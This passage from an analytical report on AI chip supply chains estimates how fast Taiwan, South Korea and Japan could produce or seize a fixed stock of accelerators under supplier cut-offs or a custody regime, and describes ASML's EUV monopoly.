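Zeng (2026), of the market research firm IDC, reports the 3-nanometer figure as a target. The 2-nanometer figures come from Borecraft's *TSMC is ramping 2nm at five fab phases in year one* (2026) and TechNode's *TSMC's 2nm monthly capacity to reach 100,000 wafers* (2026). These figures are uncertain, and Borecraft mentions estimates as high as 140,000. For comparison, Borecraft puts the limit of Intel's 18A line in Arizona at around 40,000.

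CoWoS (chip-on-wafer-on-substrate) is TSMC's method of joining processors to HBM. TrendForce relays an estimate that other packaging companies will add capacity for 50,000 to 60,000 wafers a month in 2026, which would leave TSMC with about 70% of the total. TSMC's own capacity was only 75,000 to 80,000 wafers a month before its latest expansion, at new plants in Tainan and Chiayi. Chen (2026), in *TSMC CoWoS output reportedly to reach at least 200K wafers in 2027*, and AsiaAI.FYI, in *TSMC's CoWoS Shortage* (2026), report the increases planned for 2027 and 2028.

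Packaging and HBM limited accelerator production in 2025, according to Epoch AI. By May 2026, CNAS found that the packaging shortage had eased and that logic wafers had become one of the tightest constraints. TSMC has run its 3-nanometer lines near or above full capacity since late 2025, partly by putting off maintenance.

Little of this has moved abroad. Arizona makes 4-nanometer-class chips, but TSMC's 3-nanometer and 2-nanometer fabs and its CoWoS lines are still in Taiwan. Haver Analytics notes that the research, pilot runs and know-how for processes finer than 7 nanometers also remain on the island. Van Gerven reports a forecast that Taiwan's share of advanced capacity will fall to 60% in 2027, which would still be more than all other countries combined.

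### The fixed target in days of output

Since nearly every accelerator outside China passes through TSMC, global shipments excluding Huawei's are a fair measure of how many TSMC could produce for Taiwan's government. Epoch AI has full estimates for the first three quarters of 2025, and Voronoi's *The Companies That Sell the Most AI Chips* covers the fourth.

| Quarter of 2025 | Accelerators shipped, excluding Huawei's (H100e) |
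|---|---|
| First | 2.6 million |
| Second | 2.9 million |
| Third | 3.8 million |
| Fourth | 4.4 million |
| Year | 13.6 million |

The fixed target of 660,000 H100e is 4.8% of that, or about 18 days of output. Epoch AI estimates that the computing power added each quarter grows about 2.5 times a year, which implies roughly 34 million H100e for 2026. The fixed target would be 1.9% of that year's output, or one week of production. In the last quarter of 2026, with shipments of about 11 million H100e, producing the target would take less than six days.

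These figures are estimates, and Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales* gives most of its estimates an uncertainty of about a factor of 1.5 in either direction. Even so, the answer for 2026 as a whole would stay between five and eleven days.

A count of wafers gives a similar result. The target equals about 261,000 of Nvidia's B300s. If 15 fit on a packaging wafer, that would take about 17,000 wafers, or four days of TSMC's CoWoS capacity. These factories could also meet the moving target, since even the end-of-2028 figure on the tripling path equals about five months of output at the late-2026 rate.

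All of this assumes that memory, materials and service keep arriving.

### What Taiwan would lack after a cut-off

No Taiwanese company makes HBM. Each B300 has eight stacks, so 261,000 B300s need about 2.1 million. But HBM makers send most of their stacks to Taiwan for packaging, and 2.1 million is less than six days' supply at current rates. Nobody publishes how many stacks the packaging plants hold, but less than a week's supply would be a small buffer for such expensive lines. Chips that already have their memory also spend time in testing. The stacks and part-finished chips in Taiwan on the day of a cut-off could therefore be enough to meet the fixed target, but only once.

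Micron also produces HBM in Taiwan. If half of Micron's 15% share of the world's HBM came from there, it would support about 2.5 million H100e a year, enough to meet the fixed target in about three months. Taiwan's government would have to seize the American company's factories and run them without its help.

The fabs would decline more slowly. The International Trade Administration's *Taiwan Country Commercial Guide* shows that Taiwan imported $17.6 billion of chipmaking equipment in 2024, including $3.3 billion from the United States, and exported only $4.9 billion. After months of postponed maintenance, TSMC's machines would be in less than their best condition when a cut-off began, and ASML would no longer service the EUV machines. But 261,000 B300s need only about 17,000 logic wafers even if half the processors fail, and TSMC has more EUV machines than anyone else, so it could keep a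 few running by stripping the rest for parts. That would be enough to meet the fixed target, but not the moving target, which requires whole fabs in good order.

American companies own the accelerator designs, but TSMC has the masks and layout files. It could therefore keep making its current chips, though it would have no right to. Existing copies of the firmware and software would also keep working, but without updates. Changing a design would be harder. A B300 has more than 200 billion transistors, and if its maker had scattered thousands of security blocks among them, TSMC would have to find and remove the blocks without the designers' help. Taiwan has capable chip designers at companies such as MediaTek, but they normally need years and American design software to develop a new accelerator. Under a custody regime, Taiwan could therefore use the chips leaving its packaging lines, unless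 they had working locks.

Under custody, building a data center to house the chips would probably be the slowest step. Even at the speed of xAI's first cluster, it would take four months, compared with a week to make the chips. Epoch AI finds that the largest AI data center reached 300,000 H100e in June 2025 and that the record has doubled every seven months. Taiwan has nothing close to that size. A project that Nvidia and Foxconn announced in 2025, with government backing, was for 10,000 Blackwell chips, or about 25,000 H100e. Since 2022, only about 18% of the world's AI compute has gone to countries other than the United States and China, and Taiwan is one of many sharing it. Power would be less of a problem, because the fixed target needs the equivalent of only about 2% of Taiwan's peak demand.

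### Imported fuel

A supplier cut-off would not by itself stop the fuel tankers Taiwan depends on. The island imports more than 95% of its energy and burns gas for about half its electricity, and its gas stocks are usually put at about 11 days of normal use. Vigil Consilium's *Can the energy system absorb a prolonged interruption?* (2026) examines the stockpile rules, the mix of power stations and the review of a reactor restart, but gives no single figure for how long the system could last. That is sensible, because the government could stretch its fuel. Coal stocks last more than a month, and TSMC uses only about a tenth of the island's electricity, so the fabs could run for some time after the gas ran low if the government cut power to homes and other factories.

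The 2026 conflict in the Middle East raised Taiwan's fuel costs. Focus Taiwan's *Fuel costs estimated to increase over NT$120 billion in 2026* (2026) puts the extra cost to the state power company at $3.8 billion. The government proposed a record supplementary budget of $19.8 billion, nearly 70% of it for energy, according to Eco-Business' *Taiwan proposes record supplementary budget*. Domestic energy supply still remained stable in July, even after the fighting reached the Red Sea, according to Chuang's *Taiwan accelerates winter energy preparations as Middle East conflict raises supply risk* (2026).

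A blockade would be far worse than high prices because it would stop tankers as well as shipments of memory, photoresist and finished chips. China's "Justice Mission 2025" exercise simulated blockades of Taiwan's key ports, as Voronoi notes.

Taiwan has responded by buying more American gas. The state oil and gas company, CPC, will invest up to $4.4 billion in the Alaska LNG project and take 6 million tons a year once it starts producing, roughly a quarter of Taiwan's current imports. Enerdata's *Taiwan will invest USD4.4bn in the Alaska LNG project* (2026) quotes the economy ministry on the advantage of a direct Pacific route. The deal will reduce Taiwan's exposure to the Middle East but make it more dependent on Washington.

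### Able to act, but hardly free to

Under custody, Taiwan has the technical ability to meet the fixed target, even after a cut-off, because its government could stop a week or two of exports and keep the chips. It is much more doubtful that the government could survive the consequences politically.

The chips would belong to Nvidia, Google and other American companies, and the United States is the only country likely to defend Taiwan against an invasion. Semiconductors make up about a fifth of Taiwan's GDP, according to DW, and most of that business depends on customers trusting TSMC with their designs and orders. Foreign investors hold most of TSMC's shares, while the government's fund has about 6%. Opposition parties have controlled the legislature since 2024 and would have to approve the money for a national AI project. A cabinet that tried this would risk the country's defense, its largest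 industry and its own survival for as much compute as a leading lab had a year ago.

Diverting chips secretly would be easier, at least on paper. The fixed target is 2% of a year's output, so TSMC could hide the missing chips by reporting a slightly higher failure rate. But the memory makers know how many memory stacks they have delivered, and large customers watch yields closely. A regime that counted both chips and stacks at the packaging plants would have a good chance of detecting the diversion.

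If Taiwan had already lost American protection and faced China alone, it would have a strong reason to want its own frontier AI and much less to lose by taking the chips. But it might then be under blockade, with perhaps weeks to use them.

### The power to refuse

Taiwan's strength lies much more in what it can withhold. Each month that TSMC refused to make accelerators would deprive the rest of the world of about 3.7 million H100e, more than five times the fixed target. CNAS sees no viable alternatives if demand suddenly rises, and new fabs take two to four years to build. The World Economic Forum's *The myth of AI sovereignty* argues that countries now gain power by becoming indispensable in one part of the chain, not by owning all of it. TSMC already acts as if this were true. Supply chain sources cited by Chen (2026), in *TSMC's chipmaking edge strengthens C.C. Wei's hand*, took its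 October earnings call as a sign that the company is asserting its bargaining power more openly.

So far, however, Washington has mostly decided whom TSMC turns away. American export controls restrict China's use of TSMC, and RAND's *China's AI Models Are Closing the Gap* (2025) blames the company's poor checks for the processors that Huawei got anyway. Refusal therefore works well against a state that the United States also wants to cut off, provided TSMC knows who its customers really are. The threat of refusal is hard to believe when aimed at the United States itself, which protects Taiwan and already has most of the world's AI chips.

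A general rule against making accelerators without an agreed lock would be a more believable use of Taiwan's leverage. Some analysts fear that factories in Arizona will erode this leverage. The Stimson Center and Haver Analytics both doubt it, because they expect the most advanced production and research to stay in Taiwan for the foreseeable future. They are probably right for the next few years, but the rule depends on buyers having no other source of adequate chips, so Arizona's factories could weaken it without matching Taiwan's most advanced production.

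### If another state seized the island

Analysts mostly agree that an invader would not get working fabs. *Taiwan war timelines might be shorter than AI timelines*, a forum essay, predicts that one side or the other would destroy much of the industry in a war, and doubts that China could win the cooperation of TSMC's staff or rebuild the same talent afterwards. Geopolitical Monitor's *East Asia semiconductors will decide the next US-China arms race* also predicts that both the plants and the staff would be lost. Intact buildings would not help much, because the machines need foreign parts, chemicals, software and engineers, and ASML can reportedly disable its own machines remotely. Mark Liu, then TSMC's chairman, said in 2022 that the factories could not operate after an invasion. That may be too strong, because a few lines might run for some months on stored supplies, especially if local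 engineers were forced to work and China supplied substitutes. An invader could also reach the fixed target without restarting any machines by capturing finished stock undamaged, if a week's output was in warehouses and had no locks.

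## South Korea: memory, a second foundry and imported tools

Outside the two great powers, South Korea comes closest to having every step of accelerator production at home. Taiwan's packaging plants depend on imported memory, most of it from two Korean companies, SK Hynix and Samsung. Samsung also has its own leading-edge logic fabs and can do the work of joining processors to memory. A Korean start-up, Rebellions, has designed an accelerator that Samsung can make from start to finish. But this domestic supply chain has produced very few accelerators so far, and it depends on Dutch, American and Japanese machines and materials.

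### Five-sixths of the world's HBM

SK Hynix had 50% of HBM revenue in the second quarter of 2026, Samsung 33% and Micron 18%, according to Counterpoint Research figures in *삼성전자, 2Q HBM 점유율 21%→33% '껑충'* (박, 2026). Samsung's share was 15% a year earlier and rose after the company began shipping HBM4, the newest generation, in February. The investment bank Bernstein estimates that Samsung overtook SK Hynix in the third quarter, with $8.7 billion of HBM revenue to $7.6 billion, according to *삼성전자, 3분기 HBM 매출서 SK하이닉스 추월 전망…번스타인 분석* (권, 2026). Bernstein based this on regional export statistics, so it is less certain than reported sales.

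Which of the two companies is ahead hardly matters for a Korean rebuild. If the accelerators shipping in late 2026 use memory in the same proportion as Nvidia's B300, the two companies together make roughly 300,000 stacks a day. At four stacks per H100e, the fixed target would take 2.6 million stacks, or about nine days of their combined production.

The one weak spot in South Korea's memory supply is that SK Hynix buys its HBM4 base dies from TSMC. A base die is the chip under each HBM stack that connects the memory to the processor. Samsung makes its own HBM4 base dies on its 4-nanometer process. Without TSMC, SK Hynix would have to go back to the previous generation, HBM3E, which is still good enough for a frontier accelerator.

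### Samsung's logic fabs

Samsung ranks second to TSMC in contract chipmaking, with 5.9% of the market in the second quarter of 2026 to TSMC's 72.5%. The yield of its best process, in the 2-nanometer class, rose from about 30% in mid-2025 to nearly 60% in September 2026, according to Korean reports cited by 鲍 in *三星电子2纳米良率接近60%，剑指台积电力争科技巨头订单*.

Those yields are for a phone processor, the Exynos 2600, and yields for a large accelerator would be much lower. If the Exynos is about the size of the phone chip in Epoch AI's example for SMIC, the same defect rate would leave about 22% of 400-square-millimeter processors working and about 5% of 800-square-millimeter ones. Samsung could make accelerators at these yields, but it would use a lot of wafers.

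The older 4-nanometer process is more useful for a rebuild. Samsung said on an earnings call that it planned to use this process not only for base dies but also for a large, unnamed customer's accelerator, with volume production starting in the last quarter of 2026 (권, 2026, *삼성전자 "내년 8나노 이하 가동률 100% 넘을 것"…美 테일러 팹 가동*). It also forecast that demand for its processes at 8 nanometers and finer would far exceed capacity in 2027. Any Korean accelerator project would therefore have to displace paying customers.

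Amazon and Google are also considering Samsung as a manufacturer, according to Lee (2026), in *TSMC’s 2nm Bottleneck Opens Door for Samsung, but Yield Is Key*. But some of the new business, including Tesla's next chip and possible orders from the American chip designer Broadcom, depends on Samsung's fab in Taylor, Texas, according to Liang (2026), in *Samsung's US 2nm ramp faces no room for error*. A South Korean government that had broken with the United States could not use that fab.

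Samsung also offers advanced packaging similar to TSMC's, but it doesn't publish its packaging capacity, and the big accelerator designers still mostly use TSMC. Packaging is probably the main bottleneck in South Korea's chip supply chain.

### Korean accelerators

FuriosaAI's RNGD has the clearest production figures of any Korean accelerator, and TSMC makes its processor in Taiwan. ServerNews' *Южнокорейский разработчик ИИ-ускорителей FuriosaAI привлёк $620 млн при оценке $2,9 млрд* (2026) gives the RNGD's speed as 512 trillion 8-bit operations per second, or 0.26 H100e. FuriosaAI plans to make 20,000 in 2026 and 40,000 to 50,000 in 2027, according to 이's *퓨리오사AI, NPU 내년 '4만장' 2배 증산…엔비디아 독점에 도전* (2026). That is about 5,000 H100e in 2026, less than 1% of the fixed target, and at most 13,000 in 2027.

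Rebellions' Rebel100 matters more, because Samsung makes it on the 4-nanometer process and packages it with its own HBM. Rebellions rates the chip at about 2,000 trillion 8-bit operations per second, the same as an H100. The processor is divided into four dies of about 320 square millimeters each, which improves the yield. Wang (2026) reports in *Rebellions readies Rebel100 shipments as AI inference demand grows* that shipments were due to begin in the second half of 2026. Rebellions has not published a production figure.

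These companies are still small. *정수기부터 英 AI 인프라까지…K-팹리스, 실제 공급 늘린다* (권, 2026) reports that Rebellions, FuriosaAI and two other Korean designers, DeepX and HyperExcel, had combined revenue of 43.3 billion won (about $32 million) in 2025. Their data center chips are designed to run trained models, and nobody has shown that tens of thousands of them can train a frontier model together. *South Korean NPU startups face validation hurdle in push for global sales* (Chiang, 2026) describes the companies' limited experience of operating at scale as a major obstacle to winning customers.

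### Installed and announced

For now, South Korea's AI computing power comes mainly from Nvidia. In October 2025, Nvidia agreed to supply 260,000 GPUs to the government, Samsung, SK, Hyundai and Naver. Sina's *英伟达将为韩国供应26万块GPU 与三星电子、SK集团等巨头合作AI* (2026) values the GPUs at up to 14 trillion won, about $10 billion. If all were Blackwell chips, they would provide 590,000 to 660,000 H100e, almost exactly the fixed target.

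| Project | Chips | Approximate H100e | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| State purchases, 2025 and 2026 | More than 30,000 | 70,000 to 90,000 | Bought, partly still arriving |
| State purchase for 2027 | 10,000 Vera Rubin | 90,000 | Under discussion in July |
| National AI Computing Center | 15,000 | 35,000 to 130,000 | Under construction, due in 2028 |
| Hyundai | 50,000 Blackwell | 120,000 | Being built |
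| Nvidia agreement, all buyers | 260,000 | 590,000 to 660,000 | Announced, deliveries not published |

The rows overlap because the Nvidia agreement covers Hyundai's chips and probably some of the state's. The conversions also depend on the type of chip. Each GPU in Vera Rubin, Nvidia's newest platform, counts as nearly 9 H100e.

Only the first row lists chips the state has definitely bought, and not all of those are running. Edaily's *B200 1.9만장·베라 루빈 국내 도입…NIPA, 내년 AI 산업 풀스택 지원* (2026) reports that this year's purchases, equivalent to about 19,000 of Nvidia's B200s, were still arriving in late November. The government broke ground on the national center in August, and *과기정통부, 국가 AI 컴퓨팅센터 첫 삽…2028년 GPU 1만5000장 구축* (서, 2026) reports that the center will offer some computing power from a Samsung data center in 2027. SK Telecom and Naver both plan gigawatt-scale sites, which would be far larger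 than anything the state is building.

### Money, engineers and power

Because of the memory boom, money is the smallest of Korea's obstacles. Samsung and SK Hynix sold $128 billion of DRAM, including HBM, in the third quarter of 2026, according to TrendForce figures in *3분기 D램 매출 24.5%증가…삼성 1위 수성·SK 43% 성장* (박, 2026). At that rate, nine days of sales would cover the fixed target's $12 billion cost.

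Korea also has thousands of engineers who run EUV machines every day, experience China has not been able to buy. Korea has fewer people who have designed a large accelerator or written the software to train models on one. Naver, LG and SK Telecom have trained large language models, but mostly on Nvidia's chips with Nvidia's software.

The fixed target would need power equal to about 1% of South Korea's peak electricity demand, which is nearly 100 gigawatts. The moving target for the end of 2028 would need about 9%. The grid has no links to other countries and too few lines from the coastal power stations to Seoul. Like Taiwan, South Korea imports almost all its fuel. But its nuclear reactors supply about 30% of its electricity and can run for more than a year on the fuel inside them. South Korea could therefore keep its fabs going longer than Taiwan if tankers stopped arriving.

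Ready data center space is scarcer than power in South Korea. An industry source quoted by 최 (2026), in *[단독] 정부, GPU 확보전 내년 '베라 루빈' 1만장 올인* doubts that Korean data centers could find room for much new equipment by 2027, even though the 10,000 Vera Rubin GPUs in question need only about 30 megawatts. Prefabricated containers could help. Nvidia and Foxconn plan to sell containers that hold seven Vera Rubin racks and can be running within 14 days on a prepared site, according to 박 (2026), in *엔비디아 베라 루빈 '폭풍 출하'…한국산 HBM4도 '불티'*. About 150 of them would hold the fixed target.

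### Converting Samsung's lines

If suppliers kept cooperating and sold unlocked chips, South Korea would do best to buy them. The fixed target is about 1,040 Vera Rubin racks, roughly what Nvidia now ships in a month. South Korea could also use its memory chip supply to bargain for a place in the queue. *엔비디아 컨콜서 삼성·SK·LG·현대차 언급…韓 기업 존재감 커져* (권, 2026) reports that Nvidia's purchase commitments rose from $119 billion to $279 billion in three months, mainly because of memory.

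If Nvidia's new chips had locks, South Korea would need its own accelerator. The time required would depend mostly on whether it used the Rebel100 or designed a new chip.

| Step | Rebel100 | New 2-nanometer design |
|---|---|---|
| Design | None | 18 to 24 months |
| First samples, testing and corrections | 0 to 3 months | 9 to 12 months |
| First large batch through fab and packaging | 5 to 6 months | 5 to 6 months |
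| Production of 660,000 H100e | 6 to 10 months | 6 to 10 months |
| Total | 11 to 19 months | 38 to 52 months |

These rough estimates assume that half of the Rebel100's dies work and that the government gives the project 3,000 to 5,000 wafers a month. At that yield, the fixed target takes about 29,000 wafers. Samsung would also have to package 660,000 accelerators in the same period. That is only 2% to 3% of what TSMC could package, but it may be several times Samsung's current capacity, and building new packaging lines could add most of a year.

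Recent Korean projects suggest that the design times are not too pessimistic. FuriosaAI had its first RNGD samples in 2024 and began mass production in January 2026. DeepX's first chip, a small one for appliances and robots, went into production at Samsung in August 2025, and its 2-nanometer successor is due to reach customers in June 2027.

South Korea could not reach the moving target with Korean-made chips. Doing so would take about 780,000 wafers of chips as fast as the Rebel100. Buying that much computing power abroad would cost around $190 billion, roughly a tenth of South Korea's GDP, even if prices fell by a quarter each year.

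### What would run short in a cut-off

Japanese photoresist would probably run short first, as it would in American and Chinese fabs. The Korean company Dongjin Semichem makes some EUV photoresist for Samsung, so the fabs might not have to stop completely.

Design software would be the next problem, because Samsung and Rebellions rely on American design tools with licenses that expire. They could keep using the masks they have, but once the licenses ran out, engineers would struggle to fix a flaw in the Rebel100 or design its successor. A state planning to leave shared control would therefore want a finished, tested design first.

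The machines would wear out more slowly. EUV lithography and American inspection tools would be the hardest to keep running. Korean companies make cleaning equipment, some deposition tools and the machines that bond HBM stacks, but nothing that could replace an EUV machine. However, Samsung and SK Hynix have many EUV machines in their memory fabs, and 29,000 wafers are a small job for a company of Samsung's size. The government could therefore stretch its parts and supplies in the same ways as China's government.

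If Samsung already had the Rebel100 in volume production, South Korea could perhaps reach the fixed target within two years of a cut-off. If South Korea had to expand packaging without foreign tools, the project could take much longer or fail. A new design would probably come too late, because the fabs would be in poor condition by the time it was ready.

Under a custody regime, the government could requisition GPUs already in the country, which would be quicker than making new chips. Once Nvidia has delivered all 260,000 GPUs, South Korea will have roughly the fixed target within its borders, owned by the state and four domestic companies. The chips would be spread over many sites, but moving and reconnecting them would take months.

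### Whether South Korea could use what it has

Many people would object that the United States could prevent South Korea from doing this. Samsung's and SK Hynix's fabs contain many American tools, which gives Washington leverage. In 2025 it withdrew the companies' open-ended permission to bring American equipment into their Chinese fabs and required yearly approval instead. South Korea also relies on American troops and nuclear weapons for protection from North Korea. In the 1970s it gave up a secret nuclear weapons program under American pressure, though it had the money and was acquiring the skills.

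The comparison with nuclear weapons is a good one, but South Korea now has leverage it lacked then. If it responded to a cut-off by stopping HBM exports, only Micron's 18% share of supply would remain, and accelerator production outside China would fall from about 3.7 million H100e a month to less than 0.7 million. American AI companies would be affected within weeks, long before Samsung's machines began to fail. A threat to cut off South Korea is therefore less believable than one against a state that makes nothing the others need.

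This leverage would protect South Korea's factories better than it would protect the country. Seoul is within range of North Korean artillery, and supplying memory chips can't replace an ally's protection. While the alliance with the United States holds, a South Korean government is very unlikely to give it up for as much compute as one American lab had at the end of 2025. If the United States withdrew its protection or itself broke shared control, South Korea would have less reason to hold back, and it could then reach the fixed target sooner than any other middle power except Taiwan.

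Until then, South Korea's memory makers matter more to shared control than its accelerators do, because they could help enforce a rule against unlocked accelerators by withholding HBM.

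## Japan and the Netherlands: makers of tools and materials

Leading-edge fabs in Taiwan, South Korea and the United States all depend on lithography machines from the Netherlands and materials from Japan. Neither country makes leading-edge logic in volume. Each could badly damage chip production elsewhere, but that is weak evidence of how soon it could produce its own accelerators. Japan is much further along, because it has been building a 2-nanometer fab since 2023.

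### What Japan supplies

Japanese companies dominate several products that every leading-edge chip needs. The shares below are rough industry estimates.

| Product | Purpose | Japanese share of world supply |
|---|---|---|
| Photoresist | Takes the printed pattern | About 90%, and more for EUV |
| Silicon wafers | The discs that chips are made on | About half |
| Coating and developing machines | Spread photoresist and wash it off after exposure | About 90%, mostly Tokyo Electron |
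| EUV mask blanks | Mirrored plates that will carry the circuit pattern | Nearly all |
| Mask inspection with EUV light | Finds defects in finished masks | All, from Lasertec |
| Insulating film for chip packages | Separates the wiring layers under a processor | Over 95%, from Ajinomoto |

Photoresist has a short shelf life, so a Japanese refusal to sell it would hurt other countries sooner than a Dutch refusal to sell lithography machines. In July 2019, during a dispute over wartime labor, Japan began requiring a license for every shipment of EUV photoresist and two other materials to South Korea. Korean fabs kept running on their stocks, on photoresist from a Japanese-owned plant in Belgium and on licenses that Japan eventually granted. South Korea also paid for local substitutes, including Dongjin Semichem's EUV photoresist, and Japan lifted the controls in 2023. The episode suggests that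 customers start looking for other suppliers as soon as a government threatens to cut them off, but it doesn't show how long fabs would last without any Japanese photoresist, because a license requirement is much milder than an embargo.

Japan also makes many of the other machines in a fab. Tokyo Electron sells etching and deposition tools, Screen makes cleaning machines, and Nikon is the only established maker of immersion DUV lithography machines apart from ASML.

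### Rapidus

Japan is trying to return to leading-edge logic through Rapidus, a company building a 2-nanometer fab in Chitose, Hokkaido. IBM supplied the basic process. Toyota, Sony, SoftBank and five other Japanese companies founded Rapidus in 2022, according to 凤凰网科技's *日本“全村希望” Rapidus宣布推迟尖端芯片生产* (2026), but the state is now the largest shareholder and has a veto. Japan's industry ministry, METI, calls the project a national endeavor that "cannot afford to fail".

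By April 2026 the ministry had approved 2.354 trillion yen (about $15 billion) of research aid for Rapidus, according to Tuoi Tre News' *Japan approves additional $4 bln for chipmaker Rapidus* (2026). Jiji Press' *Industry Ministry to Invest Additional 150 B. Yen in Rapidus* also lists 250 billion yen of shares, another 450 billion yen of shares and aid under discussion, and bank loans of around 2 trillion yen, most of which the state will guarantee. Together these come to about 5 trillion yen. Rapidus expects to need 7 trillion yen ($45 billion), according to Kyodo News' *Japanese government to invest 100 bil. yen in chipmaker Rapidus* (2025). Buying the fixed target of 660,000 H100e would cost about a quarter as much.

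Rapidus's early results were good. It started its pilot line in April 2025 and printed its first 2-nanometer wafers that July, though its president, Atsuyoshi Koike, would not say how many chips worked, according to Bloomberg's *Japan Inches Toward AI Goals With Rapidus’ First Chip Prototype* (2025). The trade site Design & Reuse reports that the company then showed working transistors, gave early customers a preliminary design kit and set up a pilot packaging line in a nearby Seiko Epson plant. But in July 2026, none of its 60 potential customers had committed to large orders, according to James's *Rapidus fab roadmap examined* (2026).

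In the autumn, Rapidus was reportedly struggling to make working SRAM, the fast memory inside a processor (Shilov, 2026, *Rapidus reportedly struggles to produce working SRAM on its 2nm node*). A large accelerator has hundreds of millions of SRAM cells, so a process that yields good transistors but no good SRAM can't make an accelerator. AiSeek's *Rapidus risks missing its March 2028 mass-production target after SRAM setback* (2026) cites people familiar with the project who said the company had needed working cells by the summer to stay on schedule.

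On December 3, 2026, Rapidus postponed its AI chips. It had planned one design kit for cars and robots and another for AI data centers. A design kit is the set of rules and circuit models that engineers need to lay out a chip for a particular process. Faisal (2026), in *Rapidus Delays Mass Production of High-End AI Chips to 2028*, reports that the simpler chips should still go into production between October 2027 and March 2028, but the AI chips will wait until the fiscal year that starts in April 2028, or later. Rapidus blames the delay on customers who keep asking for more. That may be part of the reason, but the company would naturally prefer this explanation to a problem with its process, and the SRAM reports had appeared only weeks before.

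### When Japan could make accelerators

Japanese companies can design large processors. Fujitsu designed the Fugaku supercomputer's processor, which has HBM in the same package, and the Tokyo company Preferred Networks has designed several generations of accelerators. TSMC made these chips. No one has yet trained a frontier model on a Japanese accelerator. The government will give Fujitsu and IBM Japan up to 76 billion yen to develop AI chips that Rapidus is expected to make, according to *The Japanese government will provide additional support of over 600 billion yen* (2026).

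The schedule for a Japanese accelerator depends mainly on Rapidus. Tom's Hardware's *Rapidus targets mass 2nm chip production in 2027, quadruples capacity ramp up* gives the company's plan from before the delay, to start at 6,000 wafers a month and reach about 25,000 a month within a year. Meeting the fixed target with South Korea's Rebel100 would take about 29,000 wafers in total. A 2-nanometer chip would fit more computing power on each wafer, but a new fab would waste more wafers, so 25,000 is a reasonable guess for the total Japan would need.

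| Step | Fast case | Slow case |
|---|---|---|
| Rapidus starts volume production of AI chips | Mid-2028 | Early 2030 |
| First large batch is packaged | End of 2028 | Mid-2030 |
| Japan reaches the fixed target | Spring 2029 | Spring 2031 |

In the fast case, accelerators get all of the fab's initial output, and in the slow case they get half. Both cases assume that designers finish their chip while Rapidus is still working on the process. Because the schedule slipped recently, 2030 or later looks more likely than 2029.

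Japan would not reach the moving target. At 25,000 wafers a month, Rapidus could make about 8 million H100e a year if it made nothing else, while a leading lab on the tripling path would have 53 million by the end of 2029. A second Rapidus fab would come too late to change this. TrendForce's *Rapidus Reportedly Eyes 2029 1.4nm Production with 2nd Hokkaido Fab* (2025) gives 2029 as the target for its first output, a date reported before the first fab fell behind schedule.

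TSMC might produce leading-edge logic chips in Japan before Rapidus makes an AI chip. Its first fab in Kumamoto has been running since late 2024, but its 12- to 28-nanometer processes are meant for camera and car chips and are too coarse for a good accelerator. TSMC told the Japanese government in February 2026 that it would make 3-nanometer chips in a second Kumamoto fab, probably from around 2028. TSMC would own the process, as it does in Arizona.

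Even with a working fab, Japan would still import its EUV machines, most of its design software, some inspection tools and nearly all its fuel. It would also be short of HBM. Micron makes memory chips for HBM in Hiroshima but does most of the stacking elsewhere, mainly in Taiwan. SoftBank owns the British company Graphcore, which has designed an accelerator without HBM, as Cerebras has. But such chips need even more SRAM, which Rapidus is struggling to make.

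### If Japan's suppliers sell, and if they stop

If suppliers kept selling unlocked chips, Japan would have no reason to wait for Rapidus. The fixed target would cost about 0.3% of its GDP and need power equal to less than 1% of its peak electricity demand. If every foreign accelerator came with a lock, Japan would need its own chips, and the dates in the table would apply.

A cut-off in the next year or two would probably end Rapidus in its present form. The company still has to install and tune many of its roughly 200 machines, and it would lose ASML's engineers before its process was finished. Unlike any other American ally, Japan could fall back on building a 7-nanometer-class fab like SMIC's around Nikon's DUV machines and other Japanese tools. Nobody in Japan has run such a process in volume, so this might take five years or more, and memory would still be a problem.

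A cut-off after Rapidus had reached volume production would do less harm. Japanese companies would still supply photoresist, wafers and many of the machines, whereas South Korea would have to replace them. Japan would run short of HBM first. The government could seize Micron's Hiroshima plant, but it would have to set up stacking lines. EUV parts would be the next problem, because Rapidus has few EUV machines and could not strip many for parts to keep the others running.

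Under a custody regime, Japan could also seize the accelerators it already has. According to *An Evaluation Framework for National AI Regulation* (Prabhakar, R S and colleagues, 2026), Japan's main public AI computer, ABCI 3.0, has 6,128 Nvidia H200s. That is 0.9% of the fixed target. Companies have many more, but nobody has published a total. If countries other than the United States and China still have 18% of the world's stock at the end of 2026, they should together have about 10 million H100e. Japan would need 6% to 7% of that to meet the fixed target, which is plausible for such a large economy but unproven.

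### Why only ASML sells EUV machines

EUV light is difficult to produce and almost as difficult to direct. Silicon Canals describes how the machine fires 50,000 droplets of molten tin per second into a vacuum chamber. A laser hits each droplet twice, first to flatten it and then to heat it to roughly 220,000 degrees Celsius, when it emits EUV light. Glass absorbs this light, so the machine has to steer it with mirrors. Each mirror has more than 100 layers, each a few nanometers thick, and takes months to make, according to TrendForce.

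ASML needed more than 20 years to turn EUV lithography into a product. ASML's *Making EUV* dates the company's program to 1997 and its research consortium with the German optics company Zeiss to 1998. ASML shipped a prototype in 2010, and chipmakers first used EUV in volume production around 2019. The Japanese companies Nikon and Canon, once the leaders in lithography, also worked on EUV but gave up before building a production machine. A newcomer would have to repeat all this work to sell to about half a dozen customers, who already have working machines.

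An EUV machine usually costs about €220 million. ASML reported €2.1 billion of EUV sales for the third quarter of 2025, according to StatementDog's *艾司摩爾 (ASML) 2025 Q3 法說會逐字稿*, and Particle.news' *ASML Posts Q3 Beat, Raises Outlook on EUV Strength and High‑NA Progress* counts nine machines, for an average of about €230 million each. One of the nine was a newer "High-NA" model, which prints finer patterns and costs closer to $400 million. The World Economic Forum gives a price of $380 million for the most advanced EUV machines, which fits the High-NA model better than the standard one.

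ASML can make about 65 standard EUV machines this year (ASML, 2026). It plans to raise that by 30% in 2027 and is considering another 30% in 2028, which would bring it to about 110. *ASML posts record quarter as AI demand outpaces expansion plans* (Gore-Langton, 2026) reports that even this will not fully meet demand. In response to allegations that an EUV machine or its parts had arrived in China, ASML has told officials in Washington that 314 of its EUV machines are in use worldwide and that none are in China.

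### Three countries behind one machine

ASML assembles its EUV machines only in Veldhoven, in the south of the Netherlands, and each takes about 18 months to build, according to PolicyRisk. But fewer than half of its 5,100 suppliers are in Europe, according to LightSource's *5,100 Suppliers vs. One Country*. Every machine needs some parts that have no substitute, including Zeiss's mirrors, the light source from ASML's San Diego factory, and lasers from the German company Trumpf.

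The World Economic Forum credits the Netherlands with "effective veto power" over one irreplaceable step in the AI supply chain. Germany and the United States also have that power, since Germany could stop production by withholding mirrors or lasers, and the United States by withholding light sources. The three governments already have something like shared control over EUV machines, because none of them can supply one without the other two. Washington has used its position to press the Dutch government, which began blocking EUV sales to China in 2019.

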